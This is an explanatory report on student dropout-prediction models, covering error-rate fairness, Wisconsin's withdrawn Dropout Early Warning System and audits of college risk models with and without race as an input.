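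At the European university, only 9 percent of the students were women. Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues trained their model on 409 students, so if the share was the same there, about 37 were women and about 15 of those dropped out. If three of those 15 had stayed, the women's dropout rate would have fallen from 41 to 32 percent, and a model could have learned something quite different. The researchers created artificial records by blending real ones, which gives women more weight in training but adds no information about women who were never in the data. Kizilcec and Lee cite another study of dropout prediction in which training data with too many men led to less accurate predictions for women.

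Training data are also old because colleges have to wait to see who drops out. In the sample in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), students who dropped out typically did so about 2.8 years after enrolling. A college that waits for these outcomes has to train its model on students who enrolled several years ago.

This does the most harm to the groups that have changed the most. McConvey and colleagues report that international enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, before a federal visa cap in 2024. Students recruited during such growth may differ from those who came earlier, so a model trained on the earlier cohorts could underestimate their risk. Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues trained their model on students who entered between 2009 and 2013 and tested it on later ones. A model trained mainly on students under the old course plan would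 tend to overestimate risk under the new one.

### When past help changes the record

Successful support makes accurate flags look like mistakes. Suppose a school flags 100 students, 60 of whom would drop out without support. The school helps all 100, and 15 of those 60 graduate as a result. The records show 45 dropouts and 55 apparent false alarms, so an audit that compares flags with diplomas would find a precision of 45 percent instead of the true 60 percent.

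The effect becomes a fairness problem when help works better for one group than for another. In the table, two groups of 400 students are identical before anyone gets help, and the system flags 100 in each. Support keeps 15 flagged students in the first group from dropping out, but none in the second.

| | Either group without help | Group helped effectively, as recorded | Group not helped effectively, as recorded |
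|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, dropped out | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Flagged, graduated | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Not flagged, dropped out | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, graduated | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 16.4% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 25.0% | 30.8% | 25.0% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |

Needless flags and missed students now both seem more common in the group that benefited. An auditor could conclude that the model works badly for this group and recommend flagging fewer of its students, which would take away help that was working.

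Coston and colleagues describe a class where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to have a higher false positive rate for boys. The same happens in a second class where both sexes attend but the tutor helps only the boys.

Training a new model on these records repeats the mistake. In the school with 100 flagged students, a retrained model may give similar students a risk of 45 percent instead of 60. If the cut-off is 50 percent, the school will stop flagging them, and without help their dropout rate will return to 60 percent.

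Coston and colleagues found signs of this in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A standard model predicted whether the county would receive another call about a family within six months, regardless of how the county had responded to the first. Its scores were too low for families whose risk an investigation had reduced. If the county had used it to choose half the calls for investigation, it would have screened out nearly half of the very serious cases in which a child was later removed from home. A model that predicted what would happen without an investigation would have included 73 percent of them. This second model seemed badly calibrated by race under the usual test because the county investigated Black families more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, it was well calibrated.

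The remedy is to measure errors against what would have happened without help. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) writes the false positive rate for group a as:

P(flagged | Y⁰ = 0, group a)

Y⁰ is a student's outcome without the intervention, and it equals zero if the student would have graduated anyway. For students who got help, researchers estimate Y⁰ from similar students who did not.

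This requires that every kind of student had some chance of getting no help, which is untrue if staff help everyone above the cut-off. It also requires records of whatever influenced both the staff's decisions and the students' outcomes. Schechtman and colleagues' study of advisers suggests that college records often lack this information.

### What more data can and cannot fix

More records of the same kind mainly reduce variance. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error tends to follow the curve αn⁻ᵝ + δ, where n is the number of training records and α, β and δ are constants estimated for each group. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the number of records halves the first term but doesn't change δ, the error due to noise and a poorly fitting model. Reducing noise requires new kinds of information, and fixing a poor fit requires a different model. Their analysis doesn't cover biased outcomes,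 which neither remedy is enough to correct.

| Cause of unequal errors | Would more records of the same kind help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Different base rates | No | Changes in schooling that narrow the gap |
| Few students from a group in training | Yes | Records from similar schools |
| Uninformative or missing records | Little | New information, and keeping track of what is missing |
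| One formula that fits the majority | Little | A more flexible model |
| Outdated cohorts | Only if the records are recent | Regular retraining and checks |
| An outcome that counts the wrong thing | No | Separate records of transfers, late graduation and reasons for leaving |
| Inputs that reflect adults' decisions | No | Records of what students did, or of how each school applies its rules |
| Outcomes changed by past help | No | Records of who got help, and a comparable group who did not |

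There is also a limit to how much new information can improve predictions. Kizilcec and Lee describe a competition in which hundreds of researchers used years of detailed survey data on families to predict children's life outcomes. The best model explained only about 20 percent of the variation in high school grades. If predictions remain this imperfect, schools whose groups have different dropout rates will still have to choose which errors to equalise.

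## What did Wisconsin's statewide system show?

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin estimated each middle schooler's chance of graduating from high school on time. The state and a team based at the University of California, Berkeley, later checked the estimates for racial bias, and their results seem to conflict. The state found far more false alarms among Black students than among white students. The Berkeley team found that the system would put white students ahead of non-white students who were just as likely to drop out. Both findings can be true only if the state's "false alarm rate" means something other than what the press reported.

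### Why the state built it

Wisconsin has one of the highest graduation rates in the United States and some of the widest racial gaps. In 2022, 94 percent of white students graduated on time, compared with 82 percent of Hispanic students and 71 percent of Black students. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported these figures in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*.

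In 2011, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor, Scott Walker, instead cut state funding for public schools by nearly $800 million, or about 7 percent, and the grants were among the cuts. According to The Markup, the department then looked for a technological solution and began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System, known as DEWS, in 2012. The system scored over 225,000 students using only records that schools already had to report (Knowles, 2015, *Of Needles and Haystacks*).

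### From a score to a colour

The department trained a new model for each grade every year, combining random forests with similar methods. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 learned from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Perdomo and colleagues list its inputs, which include race, gender, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, disability, English skills, attendance, test scores, changes of school, and the number and type of disciplinary incidents. Other inputs describe a student's classmates, such as the share who are not white.

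The score ran from 0 to 100 and gave the student's chance of graduating within four years, so a low score meant high risk. Each score also had a margin of error, usually about 3 points. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how the system turned the two numbers into a label, using a cut-off of 78.5:

- High risk (red): the score plus the margin is below 78.5.
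- Moderate risk (yellow): the range from the score minus the margin to the score plus the margin includes 78.5.
- Low risk (green): the score minus the margin is above 78.5.

Ana's 34 percent risk would have appeared as a score of 66. Adding 3 points gives 69, so her name would have been red. A student with a score of 77 would have been yellow, and one with 82 green.

A student's colour could change for reasons unrelated to the student. When the state introduced a new exam, the margins of error in the preliminary scores for 2016–17 grew, which moved students from both red and green into yellow. After the pandemic cancelled the spring 2020 exams, the department scored the next year's eighth-graders using their sixth-grade test results.

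Alongside the overall label, staff saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test scores. A student absent for more than 20 days, for example, was rated high-risk for attendance. Staff saw no rating for race or family income, although both affected the score. The Markup found that the department's public description mentioned only "student demographic attributes", and that its guide for schools didn't mention race, gender or lunch status as inputs.

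The cut-off reflects how many false alarms the state would tolerate. Jared Knowles, who designed the system, was willing to accept 25 false alarms for every dropout it correctly identified, according to The Markup's main article on the system, *False Alarm* (2023). If a school applied that ratio to each student, it would flag anyone with a dropout risk above 1 in 26, or about 4 percent, which corresponds to a cut-off score of about 96.

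The state's actual cut-off of 78.5 was much stricter. If the scores were accurate, 21.5 percent of students with that score would drop out, which means fewer than four false alarms per dropout. Perdomo and colleagues report that the department chose this cut-off early on to get a suitable number of students in each category. Schools could set their own cut-offs.

### How accurate it was

Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 students, with their later outcomes. They used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well the system ranked students. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen student who didn't graduate on time had a worse score than a randomly chosen student who did. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wisconsin's system had an AUC of 0.80, below the 0.86 that Knowles had estimated before the state had years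 of results.

Students with different labels also had very different outcomes. The table takes 1,000 students, divided among the labels in typical proportions, and applies the graduation rates that the Berkeley team found.

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | Under 70% | About 33 |
| Yellow | 60 | 83% | About 10 |
| Green | 830 | Nearly 97% | About 25 |

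By this rough count, about half of the students who would not graduate on time had a red label. More than a third had a green label, because the green group was so large that even a small failure rate meant many students. A counsellor who worked only from the red list would have missed those with green labels.

In the state's own 2021 test, 74 percent of the students whom the system predicted would not graduate on time graduated on time anyway. The Markup correctly reported that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate. That rate is close to what the Berkeley team found for red students. But a school that picked names at random would be wrong about 90 percent of the time, because about 90 percent of all Wisconsin students graduate on time. In the Berkeley data, red students were about ten times as likely as green students not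 to graduate on time.

In the PBS Wisconsin interview *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), Feathers, the reporter who led The Markup's investigation, said the department had deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more dropouts. The 74 percent means about three false alarms per correct flag, far fewer than the 25 Knowles was willing to accept.

The scores were much less reliable as probabilities. The Berkeley team found that they consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. The department told schools that a student with a score of 60 was very similar to earlier students, 60 percent of whom had graduated on time. But among non-white students with a score of about 60, some 80 percent did so. A counsellor who took the score literally would have put such a student's risk of not graduating on time at 40 percent, about twice the actual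 rate.

### Two findings about race

In 2021 the department analysed whether the system was fair and found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students, according to *False Alarm*. The department did not publish the analysis. In October of that year, Feathers filed a public records request for the department's studies of how well its models worked (*Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*, 2021). The department released records but removed the values for groups of fewer than 20 students to protect students' privacy. This is a common precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking errors in the smallest groups.

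Perdomo and colleagues instead compared students who were equally likely to graduate. Among students with an 80 percent chance of graduating on time, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students had scores closer to 60. These scores implied that about 65 percent of the white students and 40 percent of the non-white students would not graduate on time, when the true figure for both was 20 percent. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the white students first. The pattern held across the whole range of scores. The system also ranked students with disabilities and students from low-income families behind others at equal risk.

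The scores were in one sense more accurate for non-white students, with errors of about 20 points compared with about 45 for white students. But a school choosing whom to help cares about how students rank. The system exaggerated everyone's risk, and it moved white students to the front of the list because it exaggerated theirs the most.

For students with an 80 percent chance of graduating, this gap would not have changed the colour of their label, since scores of 35 and 60 are both red. It mattered if a school ranked students within the red list. It also mattered near the cut-off, where some non-white students labelled yellow were at greater risk than white students labelled red.

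The comparison doesn't show how large the gap was for Black students alone, because it groups them with Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other non-white students. It also shows what would happen if schools followed the scores, not which students they actually helped. Perdomo and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the system made existing inequalities worse.

### How both findings can be true

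*False Alarm* defines the false alarm rate as the share of students predicted not to graduate who graduated anyway. This is the false discovery rate, which was 74 percent for all students. A 42-point racial gap in this rate is almost impossible to reconcile with that overall figure.

About 71 to 75 percent of Black students in Wisconsin graduate on time, depending on the year, so if a school flagged Black students at random, the same share of its flags would be wrong. A system that does better than chance is wrong less often, and in the Berkeley data, non-white students with lower scores did graduate at lower rates. The false discovery rate for Black students could therefore be at most about 75 percent. The rate for white students was 42 points lower, so it could be at most about 33 percent. The rate for Hispanic students was 18 points above the rate for white students, so it could be at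 most about 51 percent.

These three numbers can average 74 percent only if at least 96 percent of the flagged students in the three groups were Black. But Black students make up 9 percent of the state's public school students, according to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an essay by two Black students from Wisconsin. Black students in the state's test may have graduated at a higher rate than Black students statewide. Even if 85 percent of them graduated, though, more than half of the flagged students in the three groups would have to be Black.

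The false discovery rate of 33 percent for white students doesn't fit the Berkeley data either. It would mean that two thirds of flagged white students failed to graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that even among white students with scores of about 35, far below the cut-off, only about a fifth failed to graduate on time.

The numbers do fit if the department was comparing false positive rates, the share of eventual graduates whom the system flagged. The next table gives an example with 1,000 white and 1,000 Black students. The graduation rates are Wisconsin's, but the numbers of flagged students are made up to produce a 42-point gap.

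| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 940 | 710 |
| Graduate on time, but flagged | 56 | 341 |
| Do not graduate on time | 60 | 290 |
| Do not graduate on time, and flagged | 18 | 203 |
| False positive rate | 6% | 48% |
| False negative rate | 70% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 76% | 63% |

The system in this example wrongly flags nearly half of the Black students who graduate on time, compared with 6 percent of the white students who do. But a flag is more likely to be wrong when the student is white, as the Berkeley results would suggest, since white students in those results were at less risk than non-white students with the same score.

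Much of a gap like this would arise even without miscalibration, because Black students are almost five times as likely as white students not to graduate on time. The identity in the previous section implies that a system with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would wrongly flag Black graduates at more than six times the rate for white graduates.

This reading is an inference that nobody can confirm from public figures, because the state published neither the rates behind the 42-point gap nor the cut-off it used to calculate them. The department may also have used a different definition of a false alarm. But a difference in false positive rates, unlike a difference in false discovery rates, explains the numbers without contradicting the overall error rate or the Berkeley data.

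If the inference is right, Black students in Wisconsin could complain both that the system needlessly labelled far more of their future graduates and that it may have ranked them behind white students at equal risk. The obvious remedy for each problem could worsen the other. Flagging fewer Black students would reduce the needless labels, but it would take places from a group that the scores may already have ranked too low. Giving students at equal risk equal scores would move non-white students up the list, but more of their future graduates would get a red label.

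### The department's reply

The department defended the system. "It's math that reflects our systems," its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup. Swetz said the department needed tools like this one because the education system was systemically racist. When the reporters presented their findings, she replied that they fundamentally misunderstood how the system worked, but did not explain what they had misunderstood.

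In a statement to PBS Wisconsin, the department agreed that the effect of such labels on students was a concern. It argued that schools had to identify the students who needed help most before they could direct resources to them.

The first defence reasonably explains part of the 42-point gap. If Black students are less likely to graduate on time, an accurate system will flag more of them, including more who go on to graduate. But this doesn't explain the Berkeley finding. Inequality in society can explain why two groups differ in risk, but it doesn't justify giving different scores to students with the same risk. Perdomo and colleagues consider this difference in scores a flaw that developers should fix when they train the model.

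The second defence depends on schools using the label to provide help that works. The Berkeley team's estimate is too uncertain to rule out that the label had no effect on graduation. Some students also told The Markup they found the labels stigmatising.

### What schools did with the scores

Schools did not have to look at the scores. Perdomo and colleagues found that around two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. The researchers counted a single visit as use because a district could download all its scores at once. Districts with more people and those with lower graduation rates tended to log in more often, but the correlations were weak, at 0.20 for population and −0.16 for graduation rate.

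The Markup's informal survey suggests that fewer districts acted on the predictions than looked at them. Of more than 400 districts, 80 replied, and 38 percent of those, or about 30, said they used the predictions. The districts that replied may not be typical. Both results could be right, since a district can download a list and then ignore it.

Educators who used the predictions told The Markup that they had received little training in how the system produced them. Sara Croney, a district superintendent, said the state had handed over the data and told staff to figure it out. In Cudahy, a Milwaukee suburb, district staff first wrote that they hadn't known about the predictions but that counsellors were excited to have them. Cudahy's superintendent later wrote that the reporters' findings had changed her perspective.

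False positives can matter even in a system meant to provide support. Middle schools in Racine once used the predictions to choose students for a program called the "Violence Free Zone", which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student flagged needlessly could lose class time as a result. If Black graduates were much more likely to be flagged than white graduates, they also faced a greater risk of being placed in the program.

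The state had known for years that the predictions often didn't lead to help for students. In *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (2016), Knowles and Bill Clune, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reviewed how the system reached schools. They cite an unpublished study of middle school principals, which found that the link between the predictions and any help for students was weaker than it could be. They wrote that the policy was often only just strong enough to reach administrators. The department offered a guide and training sessions, but it had no rewards, penalties or dedicated money to get schools to act.

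Clune and Knowles also noted that the system's list of at-risk students often differed from a school's own, with each list including some students who were not on the other. They suggested a new dashboard where staff could add or remove names and record what help each student received.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that there are no systematic data on the help Wisconsin's schools gave. Researchers can measure the errors in the scores by race, but without data on help they can't test whether students at equal risk got equal help or measure how many students lost help because of the errors.

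### After October 2023

The Markup published its investigation in April 2023. By September the department was studying its early warning systems and considering changes, according to a spokesperson cited in García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*. On October 12 the department withdrew the dropout predictions and its predictions of whether students would be ready for college and work.

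The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction described this to district administrators as a pause. The department said it wanted to explore data tools that would meet schools' and students' current needs. It did not mention race, accuracy or the investigation. In the meantime, districts were to rely on their own data to prevent dropouts.

In August 2026, nearly three years later, the department's web page still carried the message that the department was evaluating the future of the systems. For August 2025 to January 2026, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash Release Notes Archive* lists updates to many other dashboards but no return of the dropout predictions and no replacement. Districts still have simpler tools. A flyer from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) describes one dashboard that helps schools find students at risk of chronic absence,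 and another that previews which students may count towards a target group on the school's report card.

Graduation rates have not fallen since the withdrawal. In 2024–25, 92 percent of students graduated on time, the highest rate since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This is weak evidence about whether schools are worse off without the predictions, because most of those students had received scores in earlier grades and were already in high school when the state withdrew the predictions. The first students to start high school after the withdrawal are due to graduate in 2028.

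## What have audits of college models found, with and without race as an input?

Wisconsin never published its models' error rates by race, but several research teams have done so for other models that predict who will finish college. These audits find that models are more likely to wrongly flag students who go on to graduate if they belong to groups with high dropout rates, and more likely to miss dropouts from groups with low dropout rates. Removing race from a model usually changes this pattern very little. Few of the audits test whether students from different groups with the same risk score are equally likely to drop out, which matters most when a college ranks students for help.

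### A national sample of American students

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) used a federal survey that followed a national sample of 2002 tenth-graders. They predicted which of those who had attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. Their 27 inputs included family background, grades and facts about each student's high school. They trained four common types of model on 80 percent of the students, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits.

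The table gives the results for one type of model, a random forest. The researchers counted predicted success as positive, so false positives and false negatives are swapped here.

| Group | Did not earn a degree | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 27% | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% |

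The model flagged about a fifth of the Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate, compared with about an eighth of white graduates. But it missed about two thirds of the white students who did not earn a degree and only a third of such Black students. Brookings gives slightly different rates for the same study, but they show the same pattern.

Gándara and colleagues conclude that college models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The model they tested was less accurate for these groups among students who graduated, but far more accurate for them than for white students among those who didn't. Combining the error rates for graduates and non-graduates with each group's graduation rate gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73 to 76 percent in all four groups. The same calculation suggests that about three quarters of the flagged Black students failed to earn a degree,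 compared with about half of the flagged white students.

Again, which group these errors harm depends on how a college treats flagged students. If it offered them tutoring, it would overlook more white students who needed it, as the Brookings article also points out.

These students started college around 2004, so the exact rates may not apply to current students. The gaps also varied much more across random splits of the data for the smaller racial groups than for white students, so a college with few Black or Hispanic students could get quite different error rates from one year's test to the next.

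### Two models from the same Virginia records

Bird and colleagues built two models for Virginia's community colleges, and neither used race as an input. The course model, discussed earlier, predicts whether a student will earn at least a C in a course. The degree model predicts whether a student will earn a degree or certificate from one of the state's community colleges within six years. It counts students who transfer without one as failures, even if they graduate elsewhere.

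Bird and colleagues tested the course model on 754,209 course enrolments and the degree model on 62,618 students. They flagged anyone whose predicted chance of success was below the average success rate. The false positive rates below are calculated from their other figures, using the identity that links error rates to precision and the base rate.

| | Course model, white | Course model, Black | Degree model, white | Degree model, Black |
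|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not succeed | 20% | 31% | 61% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 21% | 20% | 36% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 40% | 16% | 9% |
| Precision | 49% | 56% | 87% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Both models were more likely to flag Black students who succeeded than white students who succeeded, and more likely to miss white students who failed than Black students who failed. The pattern was the same in the national sample. Both models also ranked Black students slightly less accurately than white students, as measured by AUC.

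At the cut-off used for these error rates, the degree model flags nearly four in five Black students and about three in five white students, too many for any college to target scarce help. Bird and colleagues therefore also looked at much shorter lists of flagged students and compared the actual outcomes of the Black and white students on them.

If colleges helped the 30 percent of enrolments with the lowest course scores, 47 percent of the selected Black students would have passed anyway, compared with 54 percent of the selected white students. If colleges helped only the lowest 10 percent, they would reach 141 of every 1,000 enrolments by Black students. The swaps described earlier would raise that to 173, so Black students would miss out on help in about 32 of every 1,000 enrolments because of the model's bias.

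The degree model also underestimated the risk for some Black students, but the consequences are harder to judge. Among the 30 percent of students it rated least likely to finish, 3.4 percent of Black students and 4.1 percent of white students finished. Closing even this small gap can require swapping many students on and off the list, because nearly everyone on it will fail to finish. The students added are barely at greater risk than those removed, so the number of swaps overstates the harm.

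The bias also depends on the length of the list. In the 2023 working paper, the degree model's bias was nearly four times as large for the lowest tenth of students as for the lowest half, while the course model's was about the same at every length. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Bird and colleagues report that the degree model's ratio was more than five and that the course model's bias was larger on longer lists. In both versions, Black students near the cut-off would lose help, but the figure of 32 per 1,000 comes from the working paper and may have changed.

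The researchers also tested whether the small number of Black students in the training data contributed to the bias. They cut the number of other students to match, but this didn't reduce the bias. Similarly, when Gándara and colleagues gave successful students from disadvantaged groups more weight in training, the gaps in error rates barely narrowed.

Students' short records explained the bias better. It was more than twice as large among first-term students as among returning students, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term because they left college sooner. Collecting more information about new students, for example from their high schools, might therefore help more than rebalancing the training data.

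### Foreign students in Europe and Ontario

Audits from outside the United States cover different groups. Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues tested their model of computer engineering students at a European university on 258 students. The model used only information available at enrolment: gender, age, nationality, type and location of high school, and admission grade. Its AUC was 0.77.

The researchers compared average risk scores rather than counts of flagged students. Students who stayed averaged 42 percent after calibration, and those who left averaged 64 percent. Among students who stayed, risk scores were higher for foreigners than for nationals, and higher for students with low admission grades than for those with high grades. Among students who left, scores were lower for women, nationals and students with high admission grades, so the model was more likely to miss them.

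The two averages also suggest that the model overestimated risk. If the model were calibrated, they would imply that about 54 percent of the tested students dropped out, but the dropout rate was 43 percent in the whole sample and lower still under the newer course plan. The test group was also small. If it had the same make-up as the full sample, it included about 31 foreign students and 23 women, too few to measure modest gaps reliably.

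The Ontario audit is much larger and more recent. McConvey and colleagues tested their replica of a college's system on 42,138 students, using information available when students enrolled. A student counted as successful only if they finished their program within the allowed time, so transfers counted as failures. The college's data did not include race. The next table shows the results after calibration but before any attempt to make the errors more equal. Its first column is calculated from the published rates.

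| Group | Did not finish on time | Flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 34% | 24% | 8% | 44% |
| International | 16% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Men | 31% | 23% | 7% | 41% |
| Women | 22% | 12% | 3% | 56% |
| Under 25 | 30% | 21% | 6% | 43% |
| 25 to 35 | 18% | 9% | 2% | 62% |
| Over 35 | 18% | 9% | 3% | 67% |
| Gender unknown | 57% | 55% | 33% | 29% |

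International students had a low dropout rate, and the model missed more than half of those who did drop out, about 1,550 students in the test data. It missed more domestic dropouts in total, about 3,650, because more domestic students dropped out.

About 80 percent of the model's flags were correct for both international and domestic students, and the researchers had calibrated the scores separately for each group, so the gap between the groups doesn't mean that the model used a harsher standard for one of them. The model flagged students whose risk was above roughly 50 percent. Few international students had a risk that high, so most of those who left had looked fairly safe at enrolment. The same explanation probably applies to women, whose flags were correct about as often as men's.

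It does not fully explain the results for students over 35. They failed to finish about as often as students aged 25 to 35, but the model made both kinds of error more often for the older group. A different cut-off would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so it couldn't remove this disadvantage. The model seems to have had less useful information about older students. The researchers note that many of them combine study with jobs or caring for family.

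"Gender unknown" covers non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those whose gender the college had not recorded. The test included only 42 of these students. The model flagged 6 of the 18 who finished and missed 7 of the 24 who didn't, so a difference of one or two students would noticeably change the error rates.

Calibration made the model miss more dropouts. Before calibration, the model missed 41 percent of international dropouts and 37 percent of domestic ones. Calibration widened this gap from 4 percentage points to 12. The researchers had trained the model on data with artificial records added to balance successes and failures, which probably made its raw scores too high. Calibration lowered the scores, so fewer students passed the cut-off. A college that calibrates its scores therefore needs to reconsider its cut-off at the same time.

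### Why a model without race can still treat races differently

A model that doesn't use race can still use proxies for it, which are other inputs that carry information about race. Suppose a college deletes race but keeps postcodes, and most of its Black students come from three postcodes where many earlier students dropped out. The model will raise the risk scores of everyone from those postcodes, including most Black students and their white neighbours, but not those of Black students from other areas.

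Virginia's models did not use race, postcode or family income as inputs. Yet nine of the ten most important inputs in the course model and seven of the ten in the degree model differed significantly between Black and white students. Black students' average grades, for example, were 15 to 20 percent lower. A model that uses grades will give Black students higher risk scores on average, whether or not race is an input.

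Using such an input isn't necessarily unfair. Past grades also indicate how prepared a student is for the next course, and deleting them would make it harder for the college to find students who need help. An input causes errors if it means something different in each group. Brookings cites research showing that SAT and ACT scores, which many American colleges use for admission, predict college performance more accurately for white and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students. Kizilcec and Lee write that these scores are strongly related to family income.

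However, proxies can be weaker than people expect. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested whether the other inputs in a dropout model could predict a student's gender, minority status, family income or parents' education. Only gender was noticeably predictable, so the other inputs did not simply stand in for race at the university they studied.

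### What happens when researchers add race

Yu and colleagues trained models to predict whether students at a large public US university would fail to return a year after first enrolling. They trained the models with and without four protected attributes: gender, high financial need, being the first in the family to attend college, and being an underrepresented minority, meaning neither white nor Asian. The other 54 inputs covered earlier achievement, the student's program and first-term results. They tested the models on 14,275 residential students and 6,939 online students who started in autumn 2018.

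Adding the four attributes made almost no difference. Accuracy stayed at 83.9 percent for residential students and rose from 75.6 to 75.8 percent for online students. The false negative rate stayed at 46 percent for residential students and 33 percent for online students. None of the changes was statistically significant. The gaps between groups hardly changed either, and the residential model had gaps for all four attributes.

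One reason is that the attributes were weak predictors of dropout. Even a model that included every combination of the four explained less than 1 percent of the variation in dropout, by a common measure of fit. The result might be different at a college where groups' dropout rates differ more.

The attributes did change how the model ranked students. In the next table, a positive number means that adding the attributes moved a group up the ranking, towards higher predicted risk.

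| Group | Residential: dropout rate | Residential: average move | Online: dropout rate | Online: average move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14.0% | +16 | 40.7% | +51 |
| Men | 15.6% | −15 | 49.5% | −88 |
| Underrepresented minority | 16.8% | −23 | 46.6% | −1 |
| White and Asian | 13.7% | +13 | 42.4% | +1 |
| First in family at college | 17.9% | −62 | 43.7% | +19 |
| Parents attended college | 13.5% | +27 | 44.1% | −14 |
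| High financial need | 17.0% | −7 | 45.8% | −60 |
| Lower financial need | 12.8% | +7 | 40.5% | +105 |

In every pair, the group with the lower dropout rate moved up the list and the other moved down. Yu and colleagues consider this slightly fairer because it narrows the gap in risk scores between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. They recommend including the attributes.

But if a college helps the students at the top of the list, those who move down lose priority. Residential students who were the first in their family to attend college fell by 62 places on average. This is an improvement only if the model without the attributes had overestimated their risk. Yu and colleagues did not compare the outcomes of students with equal scores, so their results don't show whether it had. The moves were also small; 62 places is less than half a percent of the residential list.

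In Virginia, adding race to the course model had the opposite effect. It raised the predicted risk of Black students and reduced the bias against them, especially on the shortest lists. Being Black lowered the log-odds of passing by 0.3 in the model, which would reduce a 75 percent chance of passing to about 69 percent. The AUC hardly changed, because moving some students up and others down near the cut-off has little effect on the overall ranking.

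In the degree model, race had almost no effect once the other inputs were included, and adding it slightly increased the bias. Training separate models for Black and white students considerably increased the bias on short lists. Bird and colleagues built both models from the same colleges' records, so a college can't assume a choice that worked in one model will work in another.

### Race in a commercial product

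Some colleges have bought software that uses race as an input. Feathers reports in *Major Universities Using Race High Impact Predictor Student Success* that more than 500 universities used risk scores from Navigate, an EAB product. EAB trained a model for each university on at least two years of that university's student records, and sometimes ten or more. The scores estimated how likely a student was to drop out if they stayed in their chosen major.

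The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that Navigate labeled Black students high-risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Nearly all the universities in the investigation had models that used race as an input, and several listed it as a "high impact predictor" of success.

Differences in flag rates between two groups do not show how often a system is wrong about each group. In the invented school with 150 places, Model 1 flagged 9 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B, although its scores were equally accurate for both. To find out whether Navigate overestimated Black students' risk, an auditor would need to know how many students with each score dropped out.

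The use of race is still a reasonable concern because two students with identical grades and attendance can get different scores if one is Black. An adviser who sees a high risk score may encourage a student to choose an easier major instead of offering help with the current one. The MacArthur Foundation's *Race Used as Factor for Student Risk Algorithm* states that the software pushed Black students out of mathematics and science. Risk scores alone can't establish this. It would take records of what advisers recommended and which students then changed their major.

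Texas A&M University stopped giving advisers the risk scores and asked EAB to remove race from its future models, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, South Dakota State, Texas Tech and Kansas State did not respond to The Markup's questions for its follow-up story. Removing race probably has a larger effect where race is a high-impact predictor than it did at the university Yu and colleagues studied. Whether removing race makes the ranking fairer depends on whether Black students' scores were too high or too low beforehand.

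### Should a model use demographic data?

Researchers disagree about whether to include demographic inputs. Ryan Baker, who studies educational data at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues called them "a questionable choice" in the title of a 2023 paper. Yu and colleagues favour including them but acknowledge the main objection, that a college may pass on a stereotype if it labels a Black student as at risk on the first day because of how earlier Black students fared. They add that some students from disadvantaged groups have already overcome unusual obstacles to reach college, so the group's past record may be a poor guide to their chances.

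There are also practical objections to using race as an input. An adviser can help a student who has missed three assignments, but learning that race raised a student's score gives the adviser nothing to act on. A college also loses little accuracy by leaving out demographic data, since adding it barely improved overall accuracy in Virginia or in Yu and colleagues' study.

The argument for including race is that a model without it can misjudge minority students' risk. If Black students face obstacles that don't appear in their college records, such a model will treat a Black student and a white student with the same grades as equally likely to pass, even when the Black student is less likely to. This seems to have happened in Virginia's course model. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of including race, because it can stay the same while students near the cut-off gain or lose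 help. Yu and colleagues also argue that ignoring race on principle can help preserve existing inequality.

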